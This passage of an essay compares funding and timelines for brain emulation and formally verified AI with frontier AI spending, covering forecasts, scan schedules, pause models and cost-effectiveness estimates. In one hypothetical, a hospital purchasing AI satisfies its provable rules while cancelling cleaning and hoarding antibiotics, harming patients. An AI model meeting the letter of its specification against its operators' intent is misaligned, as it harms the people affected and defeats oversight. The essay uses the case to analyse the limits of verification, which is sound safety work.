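Google is one of the four companies spending $750 billion, but it also wrote the PATHFINDER software that could make a mouse connectome affordable, and its AI lab has verified parts of Signal. Frontier spending can therefore unintentionally help emulation or verified AI a little, and the ratios leave out this benefit.

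The money comes from different sources. Governments and charities pay for most brain mapping, and ARIA is a government agency. Proof start-ups rely on venture capital. The four technology companies used to pay for data centres mainly out of profits from advertising, software and shopping, but those profits are no longer enough. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for new assets, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $24.5 billion a year earlier, and the company borrowed $28.7 billion that quarter. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24.

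All of this money can disappear, but for different reasons. American politicians cut the BRAIN Initiative's funding by more than half in two years, and no laboratory result could have prevented it. Frontier companies depend on investors, who watch revenue. The four companies lost a combined $900 billion in market value on the Thursday after their third-quarter results, partly because investors doubted that the spending would pay off. A fall in share prices makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, as Alphabet and Meta both plan to do, although it doesn't reduce the cash a company already has.

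Revenue is the main reason frontier spending can grow so fast. For every dollar Anthropic spent on compute, it earned 40 cents in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. By then, it had an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying to serve customers, and could put that towards the next model. Revenue can also help fund proof start-ups, though less strongly, since customers may pay for software with fewer bugs. Progress in brain emulation brings in almost no revenue, so each stage, such as going from a model of a fly to a model of a mouse, needs a new donor or grant.

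Frontier companies can also spend new money almost as soon as they get it, though suppliers can delay them. Microsoft lowered its forecast because capacity arrived late, not because it wanted less. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it has, and it paid extra in the third quarter to get more quickly. Investors have given Anthropic more money than it has been able to use so far. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the newsletter thezvi.

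One percent of the four companies' capital expenditure is $7.5 billion, which would fund brain emulation for 250 years at the present rate. Divided among 500 people, it would come to $15 million each. They couldn't spend it well in a year, because the field would first have to train people and build microscopes, and experiments on learning take time whatever the budget. A few hundred million dollars over several years is more realistic, since a project can order imaging equipment for a mouse brain in quantity. Proof companies could use extra money faster because much of their work runs on rented computers, but experts still have to write and review specifications. Money also isn't always what a programme lacks, as ARIA's cancelled £18 million award showed.

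The smallest budgets aren't always the furthest below estimated needs. A first mouse connectome would cost an estimated $100–300 million, or $20–60 million a year over five years. BRAIN CONNECTS has about $30 million a year, but that doesn't yet pay for a whole brain. Emulating a fly or a young fish would cost $12.5–33 million a year on Schons's estimate, roughly 8 to 22 times what the zebrafish project has had. At $30 million a year, a $30 billion human emulation would take 1,000 years to pay for.

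ARIA has allocated nearly all of its £59 million, so its revised plan is funded as intended. It is harder to say whether that is enough for the original goal, because none of the published budgets includes a cost for a gatekeeper running a real power grid. The cost of proving software correct is falling so quickly that an estimate from 2025 would be of little use.

Anthropic also has a shortfall, far larger in dollars than any in the other two fields. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion in commitments due by September 2027, which exclude employee pay. It can cover the difference from its cash and the $84.6 billion it expects from selling shares, while nobody working on brain emulation has a comparable way to pay for a $30 billion project.

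## Whether either route could mature before advanced AI

Supporters of both routes hope to have controllable AI before, or instead of, powerful AI trained from scratch. If the fastest current forecasts for advanced AI are right, emulation has practically no chance of arriving first, but slower forecasts with medians around 2050 leave it some chance. Proofs about critical software could be ready at about the same time as advanced AI, because the same progress drives both. The timing of a proof that a general AI system is safe isn't tied to that progress in the same way, because it depends on people knowing what to prove.

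### What would count as mature

A mature human emulation has to do more than run. *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether emulation will produce human-level digital intelligence before any other method. To count, the emulated human has to be "functioning, lasting, sane, etc." The word "lasting" excludes a model with frozen connections.

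Schons's dates are for the first "convincing" human emulation, which would be generic and easier to achieve than a validated one. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that he has in mind a brain whose connections don't change. If so, his dates are for an emulation that falls short of maturity, and a validated one would come later.

Verified AI could mature in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, engineers could prove that a general AI system stays within limits people care about, whatever task it gets. In the weak sense, they could prove that the critical systems an AI acts on, such as operating systems, encryption and the controls of power stations, resist certain kinds of misuse, even by a hostile AI.

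### When advanced AI might arrive

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, gives some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. At roughly that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

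The new date rests largely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which puts this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario. But METR wouldn't be surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would remove much of the reason for the new date. The forecasters also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

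The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved much earlier within a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful for coding that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that actual progress was 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive before 2029. Three months later, he and his colleagues all expected it in 2027.

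Some people who take METR's evidence seriously still think 2027 is too early to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel in April and May, gives a much slower forecast. It concerns when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is a much higher standard than replacing the researchers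 at one AI company.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047. Including the 20% chance of no AGI this century lowers the experts' figures to about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds is nearer 2057.

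These dates are probably too late. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

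The panel may still be right about when AI will beat professionals in every office job, even though it underestimated progress on benchmarks for a year. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, finds none of them especially reliable. It makes sense to plan mainly for AGI within the next several years while allowing for a real chance that it takes decades.

### How the emulation dates compare

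Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and his error bars add 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "a few decades". Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) were less hopeful, with a median of November 2073 and a range from 2042 to 2207 as of October 2025.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
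|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI company prefers AI researchers to the best human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Schons | First convincing human emulation, generic | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
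| Metaculus | Human brain emulated in full | November 2073 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, advanced AI will arrive decades before brain emulation, and before even a map of a mouse brain is finished. Schons's best case for the mouse map is five years and $100 million, while MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years.

The panel's dates give emulation a better chance of coming first. If the first human emulation ran in 2048, the experts' figures imply a little over a one-third chance that AGI would already exist. If it ran in 2073, that chance would be at least 60%. Emulation is therefore likely to come first only under a slow forecast for AI and an optimistic one for emulation.

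Those two are unlikely to go together, so two-thirds is too generous. If AI progress were slow, emulation researchers would get less help from it, and Schons's cost and date estimates already assume that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading. In October 2025, 434 Metaculus forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Since their own range for emulation begins in 2042, this suggests they expect human-level AI well before then.

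### What money could speed up

The memo's author thinks hundreds of billions of dollars in research funding, comparable to AI's, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doesn't expect anyone to provide it before AGI. How much closer the funding would bring emulation depends on which steps can run in parallel.

Buying more microscopes would speed up brain imaging. If 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, 64,000 could do it in three months and 192,000 in one month. At $250,000 per microscope, the one-year scan would require $4 billion of microscopes, the three-month scan $16 billion and the one-month scan $48 billion. The first extra $12 billion would therefore save nine months, and another $32 billion would save only two more. Staffing wouldn't be an obstacle to a one-year scan, which would need 1,000–2,000 laboratory staff to process the tissue. Including the people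 making the microscopes, the total might reach 4,000, about as many as work in a large factory. Computers can also trace neurons in different parts of the brain at the same time.

More money can't shorten other steps. Preserving, swelling and staining the tissue with chemicals takes several weeks. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, no matter how many plates researchers grow at once. A larger budget buys more measurements from each batch, but researchers have to grow another batch to answer any new question the results raise. They also have to finish testing their methods on a mouse before they can sensibly use them on a person.

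The supply of skilled people is another limit in the short run, because much of the skill comes from years of hands-on work. If AGI is less than five years away, the memo's author expects extra funding to have essentially no useful effect.

For longer timelines, the author guesses that ten years of work by the whole field before AGI might shorten the schedule afterwards by two months, and 20 years might shorten it by three. An additional $1 billion might save half a month. The author reasons that advanced AI would redo most of the earlier work better, and that hardly anyone now studies the update rules, which would take the longest.

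These guesses seem too low. The memo estimates that each failed attempt at emulating a mouse would delay the work by weeks to months. Earlier research on which proteins to stain could prevent at least one such failure and save more than half a month by itself. But even saving six months wouldn't close a 20-year gap.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that funding emulation research could also bring advanced AI closer, but estimates that $100 million of it would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. At present budgets, then, this risk doesn't affect whether emulation or advanced AI comes first.

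### If advanced AI comes first

Emulation might still follow AGI quickly. The memo's author assumes that superintelligent AI would make proofreading almost free, design the experiments and improve the simulations, leaving only the physical steps. The author's ranges for those steps are:

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Grow neurons and measure how they change | 3 months | 12 months |
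| Scan a mouse, emulate it and check its behaviour | 2 months | 4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total, one after another | 7 months | 20 months |

The memo estimates that the work would take about six months at the very optimistic end, with the steps overlapping slightly, and could easily take more than 12. The six-month schedule would require about $10 billion of equipment, two batches of neurons (one to work out the update rules and another to confirm them), and nearly everything to succeed on the first attempt. A cautious team would also want to test the method on a monkey, which would add two to four months if it took as long as the mouse.

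*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists another requirement, a simulated body and environment, which the memo's schedule leaves out. Adding it probably wouldn't cause a delay, because AI could write that software while the neurons grew.

A superintelligent AI might invent a faster scanner, but the memo's author doubts it. The scanner would have to resolve features about 15 nanometres across throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of brain and collect petabytes of data. The sharpest optical method for living tissue resolves about 1,000 nanometres and reaches only a millimetre deep. X-rays can image preserved tissue at better than 40 nanometres without slicing it, but so far only in samples tens of microns wide. At the present speed, scanning a human brain this way would take millions of years.

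*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan for rapid uploading by Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad and later designed ARIA's programme. One participant cites a far more hopeful estimate by Logan Collins that X-rays from a particle accelerator could scan a human brain in about a year and a mouse brain in a few hours. The gap between one year and millions of years presumably reflects the difference between a purpose-built machine and today's experiments. If Collins is right, the mouse stage would become much quicker, but the human scan would take at least as long as with 16,000 microscopes, and the neurons would still have to grow.

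More broadly, Schons expects AI to accelerate parts of the work enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project needs 14 years of analysis, design and programming, and 6 years of waiting for tissue, animals and equipment. If AI does the first kind of work 100 times as fast, those 14 years shrink to about seven weeks, but the project still takes more than six years, making it only about three times as fast overall.

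Failures add to the delay. If a process has 24 steps and each has a 95% chance of working the first time, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. An AI can find the cause of a failure in minutes, but the team may then have to wait months for new tissue. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, which neither faster hardware nor better algorithms can remove.

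The memo and Schons disagree less than they appear to. The memo's schedule adds up the shortest plausible waits, and Schons explains why a real project would have to repeat some of them. Schons also considers AI as researchers might use it over the next two decades, while the memo assumes superintelligence from the first day.

Neither schedule allows enough time to show that the emulation is sane and stable over time. An emulation running at five times normal speed could live through a year in about ten weeks, but the scan would have destroyed the original brain, so nobody could compare how the emulation changed with how the person would have changed. Researchers would have to rely on animal tests, friends' accounts, and records of the person. Two or three years after AGI seems a better guess than one year for a validated emulation.

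By then, emulations would be few and slow compared with other AI. According to the memo's estimate, 1% of the world's AI chips could run about 50 emulations in 2027. The same chips could run thousands or tens of thousands of copies of an AI model.

### Why proofs are in a different race

Proving software correct doesn't require preparing tissue or growing neurons, and AI does more of the work each year. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers from 1859, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That is well under half the length of the human-written proof for seL4's 7,500 lines of C. One theorem is weak evidence of how quickly AI can verify a bank's software, but finding proofs is clearly less of an obstacle than it was a few years ago.

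If the AI Futures Project is right about automated coding, the same systems will probably be able to write most proofs about code. Earlier advanced AI would therefore bring verified software sooner, though it would leave emulation less time to mature. The danger is that advanced AI and verified software arrive together, before operators of power stations and other critical systems have installed the verified versions.

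Programs can also be verified in parallel, because none has to wait for another, whereas a human brain scan has to wait for a mouse brain scan. Suppose a country lists 1,000 critical programs, and a group of AI agents needs four weeks to verify each one, about as long as Google DeepMind's system took for Signal's core cryptography. The job would take 40 weeks with 100 groups, or 20 weeks with 200.

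A shortage of experts can still delay verification, however many AI agents are available. If a country has 250 experts who can write and review specifications, and each program takes one of them five months, the specifications for 1,000 programs will take 20 months. Training more experts would then help more than buying more computing power.

Partial progress on verification is useful immediately. A verified encryption library protects its users even if the rest of their software is unverified, although attackers will look for the weakest part. Brain emulation offers nothing comparable for AI safety until very late in its development, since an emulated fly can't give advice or supervise anything.

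Ammann expects ARIA's programme to run until the end of 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace human researchers. On that timetable, the realistic outcome is some verified libraries, firewalls and small operating systems, with most infrastructure still unverified. If AGI takes until 2050, verification would have time to become normal practice in critical industries, and software with proofs might well arrive before AGI.

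### What free proofs would leave undone

Proving that a general AI system is safe would be very hard even with a machine that could prove any provable statement instantly and for free.

Nobody has defined "this AI behaves safely" as precisely as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of one half. Mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis means, although no one has proved it.

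Suppose a hospital lets an AI do its purchasing. The specification requires the AI to stay within the budget and always keep at least 14 days' supply of every drug on a list. The AI cancels the cleaning contract to pay for drugs, and infections rise. The hospital adds a rule about cleaning. The AI then buys the region's entire stock of an antibiotic, and patients at another hospital go without. Both plans came with valid proofs that they met the rules in force at the time. The hospital can add a third rule, but each rule covers only a problem somebody has already thought of.

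The purchasing AI affects suppliers, cleaners, other hospitals and anything they affect in turn, and no list of these effects is complete. A general AI system would also choose among tasks that nobody considered when writing the rules.

A broader rule, such as "never make any patient worse off", solves the problem of the list, but it again requires an accurate model of the world and an agreed definition of harm. Proofs would not provide these even if they took no effort to produce.

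The statement might also be false. Trained networks sometimes misbehave, so for many desirable properties the machine would find a counterexample instead of a proof. The counterexample would be very useful to developers, who could change the system and try again, but it wouldn't show them how to train one that passes.

Advanced AI could help with all of this, but people could rely on its help only as far as they already trusted it, and the proof was supposed to establish that trust. People therefore can't count on AI progress to deliver the strong kind of verified AI in the way they can for verified software.

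### What a pause would change

Most of the AI dates above assume that developers continue their work, but some prominent researchers want them to stop. According to Zvi, Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause until alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and security are in a much better state.

The most detailed plan for a delay is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

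A ten-year pause wouldn't be enough for emulation if AI stayed at its present level. Schons's optimistic date is in the late 2040s, which would still be most of a decade away in 2040 and would require a pause of more than 20 years. The outlook is much better if the pause stops AI short of superintelligence but lets researchers use systems as good as top human experts, which is how one reader's comment under the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes *AI 2040*. The memo's schedule of about a year, or two or three with proper validation, might then fit inside the pause.

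It would also have to hold for that long. The memo's author models a pause as having the same chance of collapsing every month. If it lasts *L* months on average, the chance that it survives for *T* months is:

- P = e^(−*T*/*L*)

If pauses last five years on average, a pause has an 82% chance of surviving for one year, 67% for two years and 2% for 20 years. These figures are only a guide, because real agreements may become more stable as governments get used to them, or less stable as breaking them becomes more profitable. But they show how much emulation depends on the kind of pause. Governments need to cooperate for a few years if expert-level AI can help, and for a generation if it can't.

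Verified AI would benefit from either kind of pause. Today's models can write many proofs about software, so even a complete freeze would give people time to write specifications and install verified programs before AI became more dangerous. A pause agreed between rival governments would also provide the international agreement that ARIA's original plan needed and that Ammann came to consider unlikely. Engineers could then test a gatekeeper on a real power grid, and find out how often its model of the world is wrong, before anyone had to rely on one to contain a superintelligence.

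## What proponents and critics conclude from the gap

Supporters and critics of brain emulation and verified AI agree that both get far less money than frontier AI, but disagree about what to do. Some would increase funding for the two approaches. Others would spend the money elsewhere, use the approaches to make frontier AI safer, slow frontier AI development, or wait until AI can do the work. Some of these views are compatible, and Dalrymple has acted on more than one.

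### Early money in a small field

Foresight Institute promotes emulation at its workshops as a way to make AI safer, but most people in AI safety work on something else. Anders Sandberg co-wrote the 2008 roadmap and co-organised the workshop where Dalrymple presented his plan for rapid uploading. The organiser of the discussion *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* thought the plan would be "huge if true", but found that people generally didn't know about it. In 2022, 80,000 Hours rated emulation a "potential highest priority area", according to EA Forum's *Whole brain emulation*. The rating means only that emulation might turn out to be a top problem if somebody examined it more thoroughly.

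The usual argument for funding a small field is that the first dollars pay for the most promising work. A simple version assumes that doubling any budget produces the same amount of progress. Doubling the world's spending on emulation would cost about $30 million a year, while doubling Anthropic's 2025 compute bill would cost $7.33 billion. On that assumption, a dollar spent on emulation produces about 240 times as much progress as a dollar spent on Anthropic's compute.

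The best reply to the argument from neglect is a strong one. A donor with $30 million for AI safety is choosing between emulation and other safety research, much of which also has a small budget, not deciding whether to buy Anthropic more chips. The gap with frontier spending can't settle that choice, which depends on how much safer AI would become if a field's budget doubled. Doubling emulation's budget might bring a mouse connectome a few years closer, but that makes AI safer only if a trustworthy human emulation follows in time.

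The guaranteed-safe AI researchers had a better argument for small sums. Dalrymple hoped that a working demonstration would make governments more willing to agree on limits, though he didn't expect £59 million to make the world's AI safe. A programme like that can be worth far more than it costs, because it only has to produce convincing evidence.

ARIA never built the demonstration, though, and proofs are no longer neglected. Investors have since put nearly eight times ARIA's budget into seven start-ups. The argument now applies better to specifications and models of the physical world, which companies have less reason to pay for.

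### The case for spending the money elsewhere

The author of the 2026 memo thinks that emulation would come too late to help with the arrival of advanced AI, and might not help much even if it came in time. The author considers three uses:

- Developers could copy trusted people to get more of their work done at a critical moment. But each copy would cost far more than hiring the person.
- They could start with an emulation and gradually make it superintelligent. But everyone else would have to stop improving de novo AI in the meantime, and making someone much cleverer would change their brain far more than a drug does.
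- Researchers could study an emulation as a working example of human values. But they can already interview living people, and language models have learned a great deal about values from human writing.

The author therefore gives emulations only a 10% chance of being useful in principle, and even then sees no role for them unless governments pause AI development. In the memo, the author estimates how much an extra $100 million, spent before AGI, would help if they did.

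It starts with how much time the money would save after AGI. The author guesses how many months the whole field's work would save, then credits the donor with a share in proportion to spending:

| AGI arrives in | Field's other spending by then | Donor's share | Months the field saves | Months the donor saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
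| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

If AGI takes longer, the field has time to achieve more, but the donor's share of that shrinks. The author settles on 0.3 months, or about nine days.

Nine days matter only if the pause would have collapsed during them. In the memo's model of a pause, the chance of its lasting *t* months is e^(−*ht*), where *h* is the monthly risk of collapse (one divided by the average length in months). Without the donation, an emulation takes *T* months. With it, the emulation takes *T* − Δ months, where Δ is the time saved. The donation changes the outcome if the pause survives until the earlier date but not until the later one. The chance of that is:

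- V = e^(−*h*(*T* − Δ)) − e^(−*hT*) ≈ *h*Δe^(−*hT*)

The approximation works because Δ is short, so the chance of a collapse during it is roughly *h*Δ. If *h* is very small, the pause will probably outlast both dates and the donation makes no difference. If *h* is large, the pause will probably collapse before either date. The donation is worth most somewhere in between, where a small change in *h* no longer changes V:

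- dV/d*h* = Δe^(−*hT*)(1 − *hT*) = 0, so *h* = 1/*T*

In other words, the best case is a pause that lasts, on average, exactly as long as the emulation takes. Putting *h* = 1/*T* back into the formula gives the maximum:

- V\* = Δ/(e*T*) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

The 12 comes from the author's assumption that an emulation would take a year. The author reduces 0.9% to 0.3% because a real pause is unlikely to be exactly the best length.

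Three more guesses complete the calculation. There is the 10% chance that emulations are useful, and a 10% chance that, if they are, governments manage to agree on a pause. If both happen, having an emulation before the pause ends reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Multiplying everything together gives:

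- 0.3% × 10% × 10% × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points for $100 million

That is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. If the rate held, $1 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by 3 in 100,000.

### Which guesses drive the result

The table below changes the memo's inputs one at a time, except that the row where the emulation takes two years also assumes a pause of the best length.

| Change | Basis points per $1 billion |
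|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Pauses last one year on average (the best case) | 0.92 |
| Pauses last two years on average | 0.76 |
| Pauses last five years on average | 0.41 |
| Emulation takes two years, pause of the best length | 0.46 |
| $100 million saves one month | 1.0 |
| 50% chance that emulations are useful | 1.5 |
| 1% chance that emulations are useful | 0.03 |
| A pause is certain | 3.0 |
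| Emulations reduce risk by 1 percentage point | 0.03 |

Varying the average length of pauses from one to five years changes the result by little more than a factor of two, so the most mathematical part of the calculation matters least. The guesses about whether emulations are useful, and how useful, matter much more because nobody has evidence that would narrow them down. A reader could reasonably put the probability that emulations are useful at 1% or 50%, and that choice alone changes the result by a factor of 50.

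Modest disagreements about the inputs also multiply. Suppose an optimist thinks $100 million saves a month, pauses last two years on average, emulations have a 30% chance of being useful, and a pause has a 20% chance of happening. With the memo's 10-point benefit, the result is 15 basis points per billion dollars, 50 times the memo's figure of 0.3. A pessimist could lower the figure by the same factor. The calculation shows what someone has to believe before funding emulation, but 0.3 shouldn't carry much weight as an estimate.

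The author also estimates that a $10 million donation would save 0.15 months and achieve 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, which the author thinks could pass the bar for a good use of safety money. A $1 billion donation would achieve only 0.05 basis points per billion dollars, well below the bar. The memo doesn't give a number for the bar or a matching estimate for proofs or any other safety work, so it can't show that the money would do more good elsewhere.

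The favourable result for $10 million needs particular caution because it depends on the first $10 million paying for unusually valuable work, which the memo doesn't identify. With the method that the author used for $100 million, a $10 million donor who expects AGI in five years would have a share of about 4% and save 0.04 months. That gives 0.4 basis points per billion, hardly better than the larger donation. To get 0.15 months, the author must be assuming that such valuable work exists, which is plausible in a field of fewer than 500 people.

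The calculation also ignores the possibility that emulation arrives before AGI. With the author's other guesses, raising the chance of that by 0.1 percentage points would add one basis point per billion dollars, more than three times the original result. But forecasters on Metaculus put the total chance at about 1%, and $100 million is only 1/300 of the cost of a $30 billion human emulation. A donation of that size probably wouldn't raise the chance by 0.1 points, so this omission seems less serious than the others.

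### Whether emulation research brings AI closer

People sympathetic to emulation noticed early on that pursuing it might speed up the AI they wanted to get ahead of. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and others suggested that the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation could produce powerful AI well before anyone emulated a person. In that case, faster scanning would mainly make AI arrive sooner and make its design more like a brain's. Eth repeated the warning in 2017.

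The essay that calls emulation research net harmful argues that solving almost every problem in emulation would be very good for humanity, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. For example, a project might work out how the cortex learns before it understands what makes people care about each other. AI companies could then build systems that use the learning method but lack that care, and the project might never get any further.

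Using machine learning to fill the gaps in an emulation wouldn't solve this problem, because a trained component can do its job well without working the way the human one does. The essay describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly becomes more alien as its artificial learning rules take effect. Building such an emulation would also show AI companies how to turn partial knowledge of the brain into a capable system.

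A project could avoid the danger by leaving out learning, but the author expects the resulting emulation, in effect a person who lasts for one minute, to be about as useful as today's language models. The author also does not believe that a single secret project could produce an emulation without leaks.

Some companies would be interested in the partial results. Flourish, a start-up developing AI models inspired by the brain, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). About a fifth of the money came from Jeff Bezos, and Alphabet's investment firm GV also took part. The company wants to build models that need much less power than language models, and says a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information.

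Flourish has raised as much as emulation researchers worldwide would spend in almost 17 years. This funding strengthens the worry about emulation research, because a rich company is looking for the kind of knowledge that the research might produce. The funding could also weaken the case against emulation later. The essay's author accepts that if Flourish or somebody else works out the brain's dangerous algorithms first, an emulation project would have little left to reveal.

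The memo's author puts a number on the worry. If neuroscience accounts for a fraction *F* of AI progress over the next *N* years, it brings AGI forward by about *F* × *N* years. If the world spends *S* dollars a year on the relevant neuroscience, a $100 million donation is responsible for $100 million/(*N* × *S*) of that. The *N* cancels:

- time by which AGI comes forward = *F* × ($100 million/*S*) × 1 year

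The author's central guesses are 3% for *F* and 7% for the donation's share of a year's spending, which gives 0.8 days. The low and high cases are 0.2 and 4 days.

The 3% figure is based mainly on history. Of 20 major innovations in deep learning, the memo lists only two that owed a lot to neuroscience: the neural network in 1958 and convolutional networks, which process images, in 1989. Another five had a weak connection and 13 had none. Neuroscience's contribution over the past five years seems negligible, and the author thinks the most likely value of *F* is zero.

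A good answer in the essay's defense is that neuroscience may have contributed little because researchers still understand little about how the brain learns, which a successful emulation project would change. The memo partly allows for such a discovery. The estimate of four days uses an *F* of 10%, which corresponds to a 20% chance per decade of a breakthrough worth five years of AI progress. But the memo and the essay mostly address different questions. The memo concerns an average $100 million of research, most of which would discover nothing dangerous, while the essay concerns research that comes close to succeeding.

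The memo calls a speed-up of one day essentially negligible, but the benefit is also negligible, and the memo never compares the two. If delaying AGI by a year would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about 0.2 basis points, roughly seven times the 0.03-basis-point reduction that the same $100 million is supposed to achieve. The harm and the benefit are equal if a year's delay lowers the risk by about 0.14 percentage points, and most people who want to slow AI down presumably think it would lower the risk by more than that. On the memo's central figures, those people should expect emulation funding to do slightly more harm than good. Since the speed-up may well be zero, a fairer reading is that the memo doesn't settle whether the funding would raise or lower the risk.

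One AI safety researcher, in a reply to the essay, agrees that a project aiming for complete emulations would probably do harm but strongly supports mapping whole brains. Scientists have already studied the cortex's small circuits in thousands of experiments, so a complete map would reveal little more about how it learns. The researcher is more interested in the parts of the brain that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. These parts contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and laboratories characterise about ten a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could help laboratories choose which groups to study first, and the results might suggest how to give an AI decent motives.

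This would make connectomes the safest part of emulation to fund and the update rules the most dangerous. Anyone who accepts the argument has good reason to fund brain maps, but much less reason to fund the rest of the work an emulation needs.

### Schons's change of view

Schons took up brain emulation mainly to limit the harm from advanced AI. He thought AI systems might act more in line with human values if people could transfer thought and behaviour to them directly from human brains. He now says he is "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development".

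That is a notable concession from the lead author on the field's main report. It seems to concern timing more than whether an emulation would share the values of the person it copies. But timing is enough to undermine the safety case, since an emulation that arrives after advanced AI can't guide how people build that AI.

Schons still wants to fund the work, for other reasons that he says may be even better. Chemists and biologists have used tools like chromatography to find many drugs and materials in nature, and he sees emulations as a similar tool for learning how brains solve problems. Researchers could also run some experiments on a computer before trying them on living brains, which would save resources in fields such as mental health. He thinks the most important benefit is that emulations could help scientists discover how the firing of neurons gives rise to personality and consciousness.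 An emulation would work the way a brain does, unlike an ordinary AI model, and would be easier to alter and rerun than a living brain.

None of these benefits requires emulation to arrive before AGI, and some do not require a human emulation. A good model of a mouse, for example, could be useful for testing ideas about anxiety drugs. People who find these benefits convincing should compare emulation funding with grants for other neuroscience, where $100 million is large but not absurd, rather than with spending on data centres.

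His first reason conflicts with his original one. He wants to study the brain's solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere", and the essayist fears this because AI companies are the most likely to deploy them. A donor who cares about both science and AI safety would have to decide which of the brain's solutions to leave unstudied.

### Using the routes to support frontier AI

ARIA reached a different conclusion and changed its programme's course under Dalrymple. The programme would make its mathematical tools "a foundational component for the next generation of AI" instead of competing with frontier companies.

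The argument assumes that frontier companies will build the most capable AI whatever anyone else does, and that they or their customers will adopt good safety tools. If so, the companies' spending subsidises small programmes that build on their models, as it did Sun and colleagues' cheap encryption proof. Each new release strengthens these programmes but leaves small programmes that train rival models further behind.

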